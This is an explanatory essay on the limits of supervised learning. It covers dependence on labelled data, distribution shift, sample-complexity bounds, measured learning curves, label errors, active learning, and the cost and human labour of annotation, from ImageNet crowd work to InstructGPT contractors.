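# The limits of supervised learning: dependence on labelled data and the problem of unforeseen situations

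## What supervised learning is and what it assumes

Supervised learning is a way of building a computer program from examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. The builders collect inputs, attach the correct output to each one, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs come close to the correct ones. They then use the program on new inputs whose correct outputs they do not know. Many spam filters and most programs that recognise objects in photographs work this way. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes supervised learning as the prevalent way to make predictors out of data.

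Supervised learning has two limits. Somebody or something must supply the correct answers, often in very large numbers, and the finished program can be expected to do well only on cases like those in the examples. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, who did much to create the field, raised both points in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021). They wrote that supervised learning typically needs a great deal of human-labelled data, and that the systems it produces are "often brittle outside of the narrow domain" of their training. Together the two points form an argument that current methods cannot reach general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform about as many kinds of tasks as a person can, including unfamiliar ones. Whether that argument works depends on what supervised learning requires, which a small example can show.

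### A cat classifier, step by step

Someone who wants a program that recognises photographs of cats might gather 10,000 photographs and have a person mark each one "cat" or "not cat". Each photograph is an input, x, which the computer stores as a list of numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels. The mark is the label, y, the correct output for that input, with y = 1 for a cat and y = 0 for anything else. The builder puts 8,000 of the labelled photographs into a training set and holds back the other 2,000 as a test set.

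The model is a formula f that takes x and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. They start with arbitrary values, so the outputs are useless at first. To improve the parameters, the builder needs a loss function, a rule that scores how far an output is from the label. A common choice is the squared difference, (y − f(x))². If the model gives 0.7 for a cat, the loss on that picture is 0.3² = 0.09. If it gives 0.4 for a dog, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The average loss over the two pictures is 0.125.

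Training means lowering the average loss across the whole training set. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce that average, moves all the parameters a small step in those directions, and repeats. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, go through the same steps for a physics problem, telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. After training, the builder picks a threshold, say 0.5, and counts every output above it as "cat". Lowering the threshold identifies more of the cats but also mislabels more dogs as cats.

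The user chooses the loss, and the choice can matter a good deal. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire should then count 1,500 times as heavily as a false alarm. For recognising cats, most people would give all mistakes equal weight.

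The 2,000 test pictures are kept out of training because a model can score perfectly on its training set and have learned almost nothing. For example, a program could store all 8,000 training photographs and give any picture the label of the most similar stored one. It would make no errors on the training set, since each training picture is most similar to itself. It may still do poorly on new pictures, and this can only be tested with pictures that played no part in building it. The test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the builder tries twenty models and keeps the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck. Seldin advises choosing between models on a separate validation set and keeping the test set for a single final measurement.

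### The assumption that joins the examples to new cases

Training lowers the average loss on n examples:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the loss function. What the user wants is something else, a low expected loss on photographs still to come:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The E stands for an average over every case that might turn up, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can calculate R(f), because nobody knows those probabilities. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) notes that the learner therefore has to minimise a quantity it cannot evaluate. The builder instead minimises the average on the examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation, and hopes that the two averages are close.

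Supervised learning assumes that every example, in training and in later use, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, p(x, y). The distribution gives the probability of each kind of case, such as a tabby on a sofa, a dog or an empty garden. The builder does not need to know these probabilities, but they must be the same in training and in later use.

Under this assumption, each test photograph is a random draw from p, so the loss of a fixed, finished model f on it is R(f) on average. The mean of 2,000 such losses is therefore also R(f) on average, and because the draws are independent, their chance errors tend to cancel as the number grows. The test score is then an unbiased estimate of the generalisation error, the expected error on new cases from the same distribution. The argument does not carry over directly to the training photographs, because the model's parameters were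 fitted to them. The average training loss therefore usually underestimates R(f).

Both halves of the assumption can fail. If the 10,000 photographs are frames from one film of one cat, they are not independent, and they hold far less information than their number suggests. If the new cases come from a different distribution, the test score may be a good estimate of performance on the old distribution but not on the new one. Seldin adds a case in which the program itself causes the change. Past data can predict how congested a network link will be, but once engineers use the forecast to reroute traffic, the forecast is no longer true.

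Even a mild change between training and use can make a classifier's probabilities wrong. Duarte and colleagues point out that a classifier's outputs have the training set's proportions of each class built into them. Suppose a model trained on half cats and half other pictures gives a new photograph a 90% probability of being a cat, which is odds of 9 to 1. The same model is then used on a collection where only one picture in a hundred shows a cat. If the cats and the other pictures look the same as before, the correct odds are 9 × (1/99), or 1 to 11, and the true probability is about 8%. Someone who knows both proportions can make this correction with Bayes' theorem, but the builder often does not know the proportion of cats in the new collection.

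### Where the two limits come from

Every term in the training average contains a label, y. Without its label, an example has no loss, so it can't be used to adjust the parameters. Supervised learning therefore needs labels by definition, and better engineering cannot remove that need without turning the method into a different one. Testing also needs labels, since nobody can measure an error rate on pictures whose correct answers are missing.

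The restriction to familiar cases comes from the expectation E in the second formula. If we sort all possible photographs into kinds, where kind k appears with probability pₖ and has error rate eₖ, the overall error rate R(f) is the sum of pₖ × eₖ over all kinds. A kind with probability zero under the training distribution adds nothing to this sum, so the model could be wrong on every photograph of that kind without changing R(f).

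Models do little better on kinds of input that are rare in the training data than on kinds that are missing from it. Suppose hairless cats make up one photograph in a thousand, and the model misses all of them and gets 2% of the rest wrong. Its overall error is 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 2%, or about 2.1%, compared with 2.0% without the hairless cats. Hardly anyone would notice that difference in a test score, and training does little to correct the failure because fixing it would barely lower the average error. If a breeder of hairless cats then uses the program and half of the pictures show hairless cats, the error rate rises to 51%.

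A model may succeed on cases unlike those in its training data. A network that has learned the shape of a cat's face, for example, may well recognise a hairless cat even if its training images included none. The mathematics doesn't guarantee success or failure on unfamiliar cases, so people have to test the model on them.

### ImageNet and the decade of labelled data

For years, the need for labels looked more like a way to make progress than an obstacle. ImageNet, a collection labelled by online crowd workers, had 14,197,122 annotated images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2010 a yearly contest used part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and a test set whose labels the organisers kept private. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for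 which the correct label is not among the model's five likeliest answers. In 2012 a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units, won with 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its builders, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint with a new prologue, that most vision researchers had until then thought a vision system needed careful design by hand. This type of network was decades old, but they write that it had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". The 2012 model had both, with 60 million parameters and five to six days of training on two graphics processors. Computer vision researchers soon dropped their hand-made methods, and supervised training of deep networks on large labelled collections became the dominant approach of the decade. By 2017 the winning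 error was 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), against roughly 5% for a trained person, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

### Answers that no annotator supplies

Labels can come from sources other than annotators, the people paid to attach them. In the electron and proton example of Duarte and colleagues, a simulator generates the training data, and the label records which particle it was set to produce. Seldin's opening example uses homework grades to predict whether a student will pass the final exam. The labels are last year's results, which the university already had on file.

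Self-supervised learning goes further by taking the answers from the data itself. It hides part of each example and trains the model to fill it in. In an example from Duarte and colleagues, the model is given "The Milky Way is a … galaxy" and should produce "spiral". One method for images hides about three quarters of each picture and trains the network to reconstruct the hidden part. Bengio and colleagues argue that, besides the price of labels, another reason to want such methods is how little information labels carry. A label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, so "cat" or "not cat" carries at most one bit and one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories about ten. The photograph itself contains far more. Developers mostly use self-supervised learning as a first, general stage of training, before a later stage that uses fewer human labels.

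Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in their first stage by predicting the next word (strictly the next token, a word or a piece of one). In "The cat sat on the mat", the input "The" has the label "cat", the input "The cat" has the label "sat", and so on, which makes five labelled examples out of six words. The model gives a probability to every word it knows, the loss is high when the actual next word got a low probability, and gradient descent adjusts the model to reduce the loss. This is how the cat classifier learns too, except that no person has to supply the labels. For this reason Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, a paper on what AI suggests about human learning, counts it as supervised learning in the straightforward sense, with labels made automatically from raw text. Duarte and colleagues put it in a separate category, but they describe the same calculation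 and disagree only about what to call it. Rothschild also concedes that almost any learning problem can be recast as a supervised one on paper. In his view, the important finding is that networks could solve the recast problem for language.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of given correct answers. From one state, such as a chess position, the system takes an action, reaches a new state, and receives a number called a reward. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. In chess, the only reward may come from the win or loss at the end, so the system isn't told which of forty moves led to the result. One common remedy, temporal-difference learning, trains a network to predict how promising a position is, using the network's own estimate from a little later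 in the game as the target. Rothschild sees supervised learning within this too, though here the system has to compute its targets as it goes. Bengio and colleagues note that learning from rewards alone takes a very large number of interactions.

Labelled data is not always human-labelled data, and confusing the two leads to mistaken arguments about the limits of AI. Annotation is slow and expensive, which is a drawback of methods that need annotators. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to a model trained to predict the next word, because its labels come from text that people wrote for other reasons. Such a model still relies on the same-distribution assumption. Some kinds of text are rare, just as some kinds of photograph are, and a model with a low average loss on next words can still have a high loss on a kind of passage that its training text hardly contains.

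## How many labelled examples a task needs

Learning theory has a formula for how many labelled examples are enough when the program chooses from a fixed list of simple rules. The formula is of little use for large neural networks, whose builders rely on measurement instead.

### A bound for a finite list of rules

Suppose a program must choose a rule from a finite list H, and one rule on the list is correct in every case. The program receives n labelled examples, drawn independently from one distribution. It discards every rule that gets an example wrong and chooses any one of the rest. The correct rule is never discarded, but a bad rule may also get all n examples right by chance.

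Call a rule bad if its error rate on new cases is above ε. It gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives all n examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). The list holds at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × exp(−εn). To keep that chance below δ, the builder needs

n ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The UW-Madison lecture slides *Learning Theory Part 1* credit this result to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. A learned rule is "probably approximately correct" if the chance that its error exceeds ε is at most δ.

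A learner might classify mushrooms by 20 yes/no features, using a rule such as "edible if it has gills and does not have a red cap". A rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3²⁰ possible rules, about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 22. Allowing a 5% chance of failure adds 3, so the number of examples needed, n, is about 25/ε, where ε is the error rate. This is about 2,500 examples for 1% error and 25,000 for 0.1%.

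The length of the list has surprisingly little effect on how many examples are needed. Another 20 features would square the number of rules but require only about 2,200 more examples at 1% error. Accuracy has a larger effect, since cutting the error rate to a tenth takes ten times as many examples.

If no rule on the list is perfect, the task needs more examples. The factor 1/ε becomes 1/(2ε²), and the guarantee is only that the error on new cases exceeds the training error by no more than ε. The mushroom task then needs about 125,000 examples for a margin of 1%, and 12.5 million for 0.1%.

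A longer list of candidate rules needs more examples because it is more likely to include a rule that fits by chance. Schapire and Cofer (2018) describe a classroom demonstration of this in *COS 511*, the notes of a Princeton course. Schapire asked students to write down a 0 or a 1 for each whole number from 1 to 30. The student who did best on the first ten numbers got 20% of them wrong and 40% of the next ten wrong. Schapire had produced the correct answers by flipping coins, so there was nothing to learn, and with enough students somebody was bound to do well on the first ten.

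### Why the bound is little use for large networks

The neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had 60 million parameters. If each takes 32 bits of storage, there are 2 to the power 1.92 billion possible settings, and ln|H| is about 1.3 billion. For 1% error, the formula gives a requirement of about 130 billion labelled images. The network worked well with 1.2 million. For that many images, the formula guarantees only that the error is below about 110,000%. *Sparse Semantic Dimension* (2026), discussed below, notes that standard bounds for deep networks often exceed 100%.

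Theorists have a subtler measure than counting, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a class of rules can fit whatever their labels are. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is three. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed why this measure doesn't explain how well a neural network does on new examples. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave every training image a random label. A network with 1.6 million parameters still learned the training set perfectly, but it got only 9.8% of the test images right, about what guessing would achieve. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again learned the training set perfectly but got 85.8% of the test images right.

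A bound that depends only on the network's design, the number of examples and the training error must be the same for both runs. Since it must hold for the run with 90% error, it can't guarantee an error below 90% for the run with 14%. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this does not mean that deep networks generalise badly. A useful bound has to depend on the rule that training arrives at, for example on how large its parameters are or how far they can be compressed.

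Researchers have since found bounds of this kind that fall below the level of random guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that those for large language models apply to compressed versions, such as Llama 2 with its parameters cut to two bits each, and may not hold for the originals. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, at 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. That bound is too loose to use in planning a dataset.

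### Measured learning curves

Builders can instead train a model on, say, 1%, 2% and 4% of their data, test every version on the same held-out cases, and plot the error against n. Over much of its length, this learning curve is often close to a power law:

error = a × n^(−b)

Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^(−b), so halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. That is 4 times as much if b is 0.5, 16 times if it is 0.25 and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100, 10,000 and ten billion times as much data for the same values of b.

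Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found smaller exponents on every task they measured. They trained networks on random portions of large datasets, roughly doubling the portion each time and looking for the best model size for each one.

| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
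|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times |
| ImageNet, single best guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | nearly 40,000 times |

The last two rows concern the loss on text, which can't be halved indefinitely because no amount of data makes the next word certain. The labels for these two tasks are already in the text. The curves were much steeper for pictures and speech, where people usually had to supply the labels.

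The power law doesn't hold at either end of the curve. With fewer than about 25 images per class, or 25,000 in all, the ImageNet models did no better than guessing. At the other end, Hestness and colleagues expected the error to level off at a minimum that more data cannot reduce, although their large tasks had not yet reached one. Changes in network design moved the curves down without making them steeper. A better design therefore reached the same error with a fixed fraction of the data, but halving the error still required multiplying the data by the same factor as before.

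Later measurements vary widely. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students fit curves for older methods, such as decision trees and linear models, on 18 tables of up to 54,000 rows. The median exponent was 0.495, close to the theoretical 0.5. Part of the difference from the 2017 figures may come from the formula, because Ding added to the power law a floor, or error that more data cannot remove. Subtracting this floor makes the remaining error appear to fall faster. For gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, the median floor on yes/no tasks was 0.208 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

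Forecasts from such a curve are also uncertain. Ding's students followed the same written protocol with the same random seed, but their exponents for the same task differed by about 14% on average. At b = 0.25, a change of that size can shift a forecast of 16 times the data to anywhere from 11 to 25 times.

For larger tables, *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) measured error on eight practical tasks, using from 10,000 to about ten million examples. The exponents, also fitted with a floor, ranged from 0.0055 for estimating delivery times to 0.34 for bank fraud and market forecasts. On most tasks, nine different methods had nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the steepness depends more on the task than on the method. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) offers an explanation. In its model, a learner masters a situation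 by encountering it. Error falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, but follows a power law if many are rare, because the remaining errors lie in situations that take ever longer to turn up. The model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another, which is the main purpose of a neural network. Novikov also warns that three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a power law alone doesn't prove that rare cases are the cause.

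More data can make a model worse. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves from 265 datasets, and found that about 14% of the curves either showed error rising significantly at some point or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. The share was about 2% for single decision trees and 28% for a simple neural network. Predictions extrapolated from a few small training runs will therefore sometimes be wrong.

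### What wrong labels do

All these calculations assume the labels are correct. When some are wrong, the damage depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

Suppose 30% of the labels in a ten-class collection are wrong, and the wrong ones are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Then 70% of the cat pictures are still labelled "cat", and about 3% have each of the other labels. With enough pictures, "cat" remains the model's best answer. If the error rate is r and there are K classes, the correct label stays the most common one as long as 1 − r is larger than r/(K − 1), which means r must be below 1 − 1/K, or 90% for ten classes. But if every wrongly labelled cat is labelled "dog", the limit drops to 50%. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) proves the same two thresholds for a family of loss functions designed to resist bad labels.

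In practice, random labelling errors increase the number of examples a task needs. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that networks tolerated almost any amount of noise if they had enough correct labels, and that the number of correct labels they needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of wrong labels to right ones. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025), which cites earlier experiments, confusing particular classes with each other in 20% of the labels can lower test accuracy by up to about 20%. If annotators label every hairless cat "not cat", collecting more labels from the same annotators reinforces the mistake.

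In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used test sets and found that real errors are mostly patterned. They used trained models to flag labels that looked wrong, then showed each flagged example to five online workers, though for the two largest sets they showed only a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels failed this check.

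| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs, 256 classes | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
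| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 10.12% |

The average is 3.3%, and the true figure is probably higher, because the workers checked only the labels that the models had flagged. For ImageNet, the audit implies that a program that identified every image correctly would lose up to six percentage points. A model that scores better than that has probably learned some of the annotators' habits. Northcutt and colleagues saw signs of this in the mislabelled images, where larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than small ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on the whole test set, but with 6% more mislabelled images, a small network would have overtaken a larger one.

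Northcutt and colleagues published corrected versions of the test sets, but ImageNet has proved hard to correct fully. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports a new annotation of 625 of its classes, in which about 40% of the images had more than one valid label and about 5% had none among the thousand available. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) notes that earlier corrections contradict each other, partly because they kept the original classes, some of which overlap. It also shows that the errors carried over into newer test sets built from ImageNet images.

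Wrong labels collect in test sets that are meant to be difficult. Suppose 600 of 10,000 images have wrong labels, and a good model misclassifies 5% of the other 9,400, or 470. If it also disagrees with all 600 wrong labels, it appears to fail on 1,070 images, and more than half of those failures are the annotators' mistakes. ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models had failed on, seems to have this problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of its labels are wrong, or 44% after allowing for mistakes in the checking. Anyone who gathers a model's failures to study unusual cases has to check the labels first.

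### Letting the model choose what to label

The formula and the curves also assume that the builder labels a random sample. In active learning, the builder uses the model to help choose which examples to label. The builder labels a few examples, trains a model on them and runs it on a large pool of unlabelled cases. A program picks the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, an annotator labels those, and the builder retrains the model.

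On some problems, a learner that chooses which examples to label needs far fewer labels. Suppose a battery fails above some unknown temperature, and each label is a laboratory test at one temperature. Schapire and Cofer show that (1/ε) × ln(2/δ) random tests are enough to find the threshold, where ε is the error allowed and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For 0.1% error and a 5% chance of exceeding it, that is 3,689 tests. An active learner can instead take 3,689 random temperatures without testing them, sort them and test the middle one. If the battery fails there, it would fail at every higher temperature too, so one test settles half of the answers. Repeating this on the remaining half settles all 3,689 in twelve tests, because 2¹² is 4,096. Allowing 1% error would only reduce the twelve tests to nine.

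This works because each test result settles many others. Suppose instead that the battery fails only within a narrow band that covers a thousandth of the range. Each test outside the band rules out very little, so finding the band may take up to about 1,000 tests. The halving method can locate the band's edges only after that. Active learning therefore helps a builder refine a roughly located boundary faster, but it helps much less in finding a small region that nobody knew about.

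Noisy answers also reduce the number of labels saved. One wrong answer sends the halving method into the wrong half, so the builder has to repeat each test and take the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, three repeats make the majority right more than 95% of the time. If 45% are wrong, reaching that level takes about 270 repeats. The least certain cases also tend to be ones that people find ambiguous, so a program that picks them will often get unreliable labels. With neural networks, builders usually request labels in batches, and some labels are wasted because the most uncertain cases in a pool may be near copies of each other. Most methods now include some less uncertain cases to get more variety.

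The program also relies on the model's estimate of its own certainty. If a model trained on furry cats classifies a hairless one as a dog with 99% confidence, the picture will go to the bottom of the queue, although its label would be among the most useful in the pool. If the pool contains no hairless cats, no selection method can find one. A larger pool costs little because it needs no labels, but it helps only with cases that occur where the builder collects data. The builder can also generate artificial cases for people to label, but a generator trained on the same pool will mostly produce variations on the examples already there.

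## Who produces the labels and what it costs

Most labels come from people who apply written rules to one item at a time. Their pay ranges from about two cents a picture to several hundred dollars an hour. The rules, the division of the work and the choice of people affect both the price of a dataset and the kinds of mistakes in it.

### From guidelines to finished labels

Before labelling street photographs for driverless cars, a team has to decide which kinds of things to label. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, chose 30 classes based on how often each appears, how much it matters for the application and how much effort it takes to mark. They then dropped the rarest classes from their benchmark, leaving 19, so failing to recognise the other 11 doesn't lower a program's score.

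The written guidelines have to settle cases that look trivial until two people disagree about them, such as whether the box around a man should include the place where his legs must be when a parked van hides them. For the ImageNet contest, Russakovsky and colleagues ruled that a box covers only the visible parts, because annotators disagree about where the hidden ones are. Either rule would work for many purposes, but a model trained on boxes drawn under one rule will look inaccurate on a test that uses the other.

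Next, the builders split the work into tasks that a stranger can do without knowing the rest of the project. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a collection of everyday scenes, has 91 kinds of object and about 328,000 images. Asking about each kind in each image would take 30 million answers, or 240 million with the eight annotators the builders eventually used per question. They asked about broad groups of objects first, and about specific kinds only where a group was present. For the boxes in the ImageNet contest, one worker drew a box around one object, a second checked it, and a third checked whether any object still lacked a box. Drawing takes much longer than checking, so this cost less than having several people draw the same box and comparing the results. In a trial on ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate and 97.9% of the images had no box missing.

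On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, a requester can admit large numbers of workers with little screening and reject bad work afterwards. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) did this when it repeated the labelling of ImageNet. Each task showed 480 candidate pictures for one category, about 360 of them from the original ImageNet, and the worker selected the ones that fitted. The researchers rejected the work if the worker had selected fewer than a third of those 360 or fewer than 30 pictures in all. A worker could therefore miss half of the original ImageNet pictures and still pass. Because the check used the old labels as its standard, careful workers could also have their work rejected if they disagreed with those labels often enough.

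Several people usually answer the same question, and the majority answer becomes the label, because individuals make mistakes and some don't follow the instructions. Five votes cost five times as much as one, so ImageNet's builders varied the number of votes per picture. For each category, at least ten people voted on a first batch of pictures. The builders used those votes to calculate how reliable a given level of agreement was, then collected votes on each remaining picture until it reached a set level of confidence. Confirming that a picture shows a cat takes few votes, but confirming that it shows a Burmese cat might take five. Voting cannot correct a mistake that the annotators share, such as taking a Siamese for a Burmese.

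Repeated answers also give a measure of how clear the rules are, though the plain percentage of matching answers can be flattering. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of a set of photographs "cat", and their answers match on 91% of them. Two people marking 10% at random would already match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

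κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Reviewers catch careless work by mixing in items with known answers or by checking a sample. These checks only test whether annotators correctly answered the question they were asked. An independent group found that 99.7% of ImageNet's labels were correct, but a later audit by Northcutt and colleagues estimated that nearly 6% of the contest's images were mislabelled. The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap. ImageNet's workers judged whether a picture contained a given object, but a photograph of a desk may contain a laptop, a mug and a lamp, and only one of these is its official label.

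Low agreement between annotators often means the rule is at fault, and the builders then have to change it. An older image collection had a class called "potted plant", which annotators applied so inconsistently that Russakovsky and colleagues narrowed it to "flower pot". OpenAI asked its annotators whether a chatbot's answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question partway through because they had to guess how someone would use the answer. It asked instead about specific features such as violent content. After a change like this, the builders must redo the old labels or accept a dataset in which the same label means two things.

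### The cost of a labelled street scene

The Cityscapes photographs came from a camera behind a car's windscreen in 50 cities, mostly in Germany. For 5,000 of them, in-house annotators traced the outline of every object, working from the back of the scene to the front so that they drew each boundary only once. Tracing and checking took more than an hour and a half per image on average:

5,000 images × 1.5 hours = 7,500 hours

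At 1,800 working hours a year, this would take one person more than four years. A million images at the same rate would take 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for more than 800 people. Even at $10 an hour, the wages would come to $15 million. The camera took 17 pictures a second, so it could record a million in a little over 16 hours. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so nobody would label them all. Cordts and colleagues labelled one frame from each 30-frame clip.

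Annotators also labelled another 20,000 images with a faster method, drawing rough shapes that stayed inside each object and spending less than seven minutes on an image. This took at most about 2,300 hours and covered 26 billion pixels, compared with 9.4 billion for the careful version, so an hour of rough work labelled about nine times as many pixels. Where the two versions overlapped, they matched on 97% of pixels. However, the rough version left about a third of each image unlabelled, including the edges of objects, and a self-driving car has to detect where a pedestrian ends and the road begins.

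Even careful annotators disagree about some pixels. When two people separately labelled the same 30 images, their labels matched on 96% of pixels. Agreement rises to 98% after excluding pixels that either person marked "void", the label for anything unclear. Void pixels are left out of both training and testing, so the void label makes the data more consistent by removing some of the most difficult parts of the scene. A high percentage of matching pixels can also hide serious mistakes, because a distant pedestrian may cover fewer than a thousand of an image's two million pixels.

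### Crowd workers, outsourcing firms and a team of forty

ImageNet's builders gathered candidate pictures from search engines, using queries in several languages, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to verify them. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, said in a 2015 TED talk that almost 50,000 people in 167 countries had taken part. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls this an example of "ghost work", a term the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri use for paid labour that the users of the finished product never see. Each label cost little. *Neglected Free Lunch* reports paying Amazon a 20% fee of $4,060.80, which implies about $20,300 for the workers and $24,400 in all. Spread over the 1.28 million training images in the ImageNet contest, that would be about two cents each.

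Developing driverless cars required more careful labelling, and new companies formed to provide it. Scale AI, founded in 2016, labelled camera and laser recordings for car developers, partly through a subsidiary called Remotasks that recruited freelancers in countries such as the Philippines and Kenya. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that nearly all of the 36 Remotasks workers it interviewed had had payments delayed, reduced or cancelled. Scale replied that such problems were extremely rare.

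In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya label passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter to detect such text. The workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and three said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said that the target was 70 passages, that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered managers and other costs. It also said that workers could see therapists, but the four called the counselling rare and unhelpful. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama had ended the contract early, in February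 2022.

Four interviews are too few to establish how common such harm is. There is evidence from a larger group, content moderators, who view similar material to remove it from social media. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for a Sama company. He had examined volunteers for a lawsuit against that company and Facebook's owner, Meta, so the figure isn't a rate for all moderators either. But with so many diagnoses, it is hard to attribute the Time accounts to a few unusually sensitive workers. Meta did not comment on the medical reports because of the lawsuit, but said that its contracts require counselling and pay above the local industry standard.

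InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, relied on a much smaller team of about 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Applicants took a test of how well they recognised harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Those who passed received training and detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

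The contractors wrote model answers for about 13,000 prompts, which are users' requests to the model. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers that models had produced. Ranking saves labour because ordering four answers settles 6 pairwise comparisons, and ordering nine settles 36. OpenAI trained a second model on these rankings to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. That model then scored answers to 31,000 further prompts that no person had labelled. Evaluators preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original language model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

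This work required much more personal judgment than deciding whether a picture shows a cat. The contractors had to infer what a user wanted from a short request, and skip the request if they couldn't tell. When helping the user conflicted with avoiding harm, they put helpfulness first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, a kappa of about 0.45 if guessing gives 50% agreement. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task, and researchers on an earlier project had agreed about as often. They acknowledge that their method fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. As a partial check, they trained models to predict the preferences of four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the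 rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% for the first group to 69.6% for the second, so the preferences were not peculiar to individuals, but all of the contractors had passed the same screening.

### Why developers began to pay more for fewer labels

InstructGPT also gave developers a reason to prefer a small set of purpose-made examples to a much larger set of existing ones. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two compilations of existing language datasets. Both versions did slightly worse than the one trained only on 13,000 prompts with example answers. The public datasets consisted largely of tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The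 comparison favoured OpenAI's own data because the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, but these were the kinds of requests OpenAI wanted its model to handle well.

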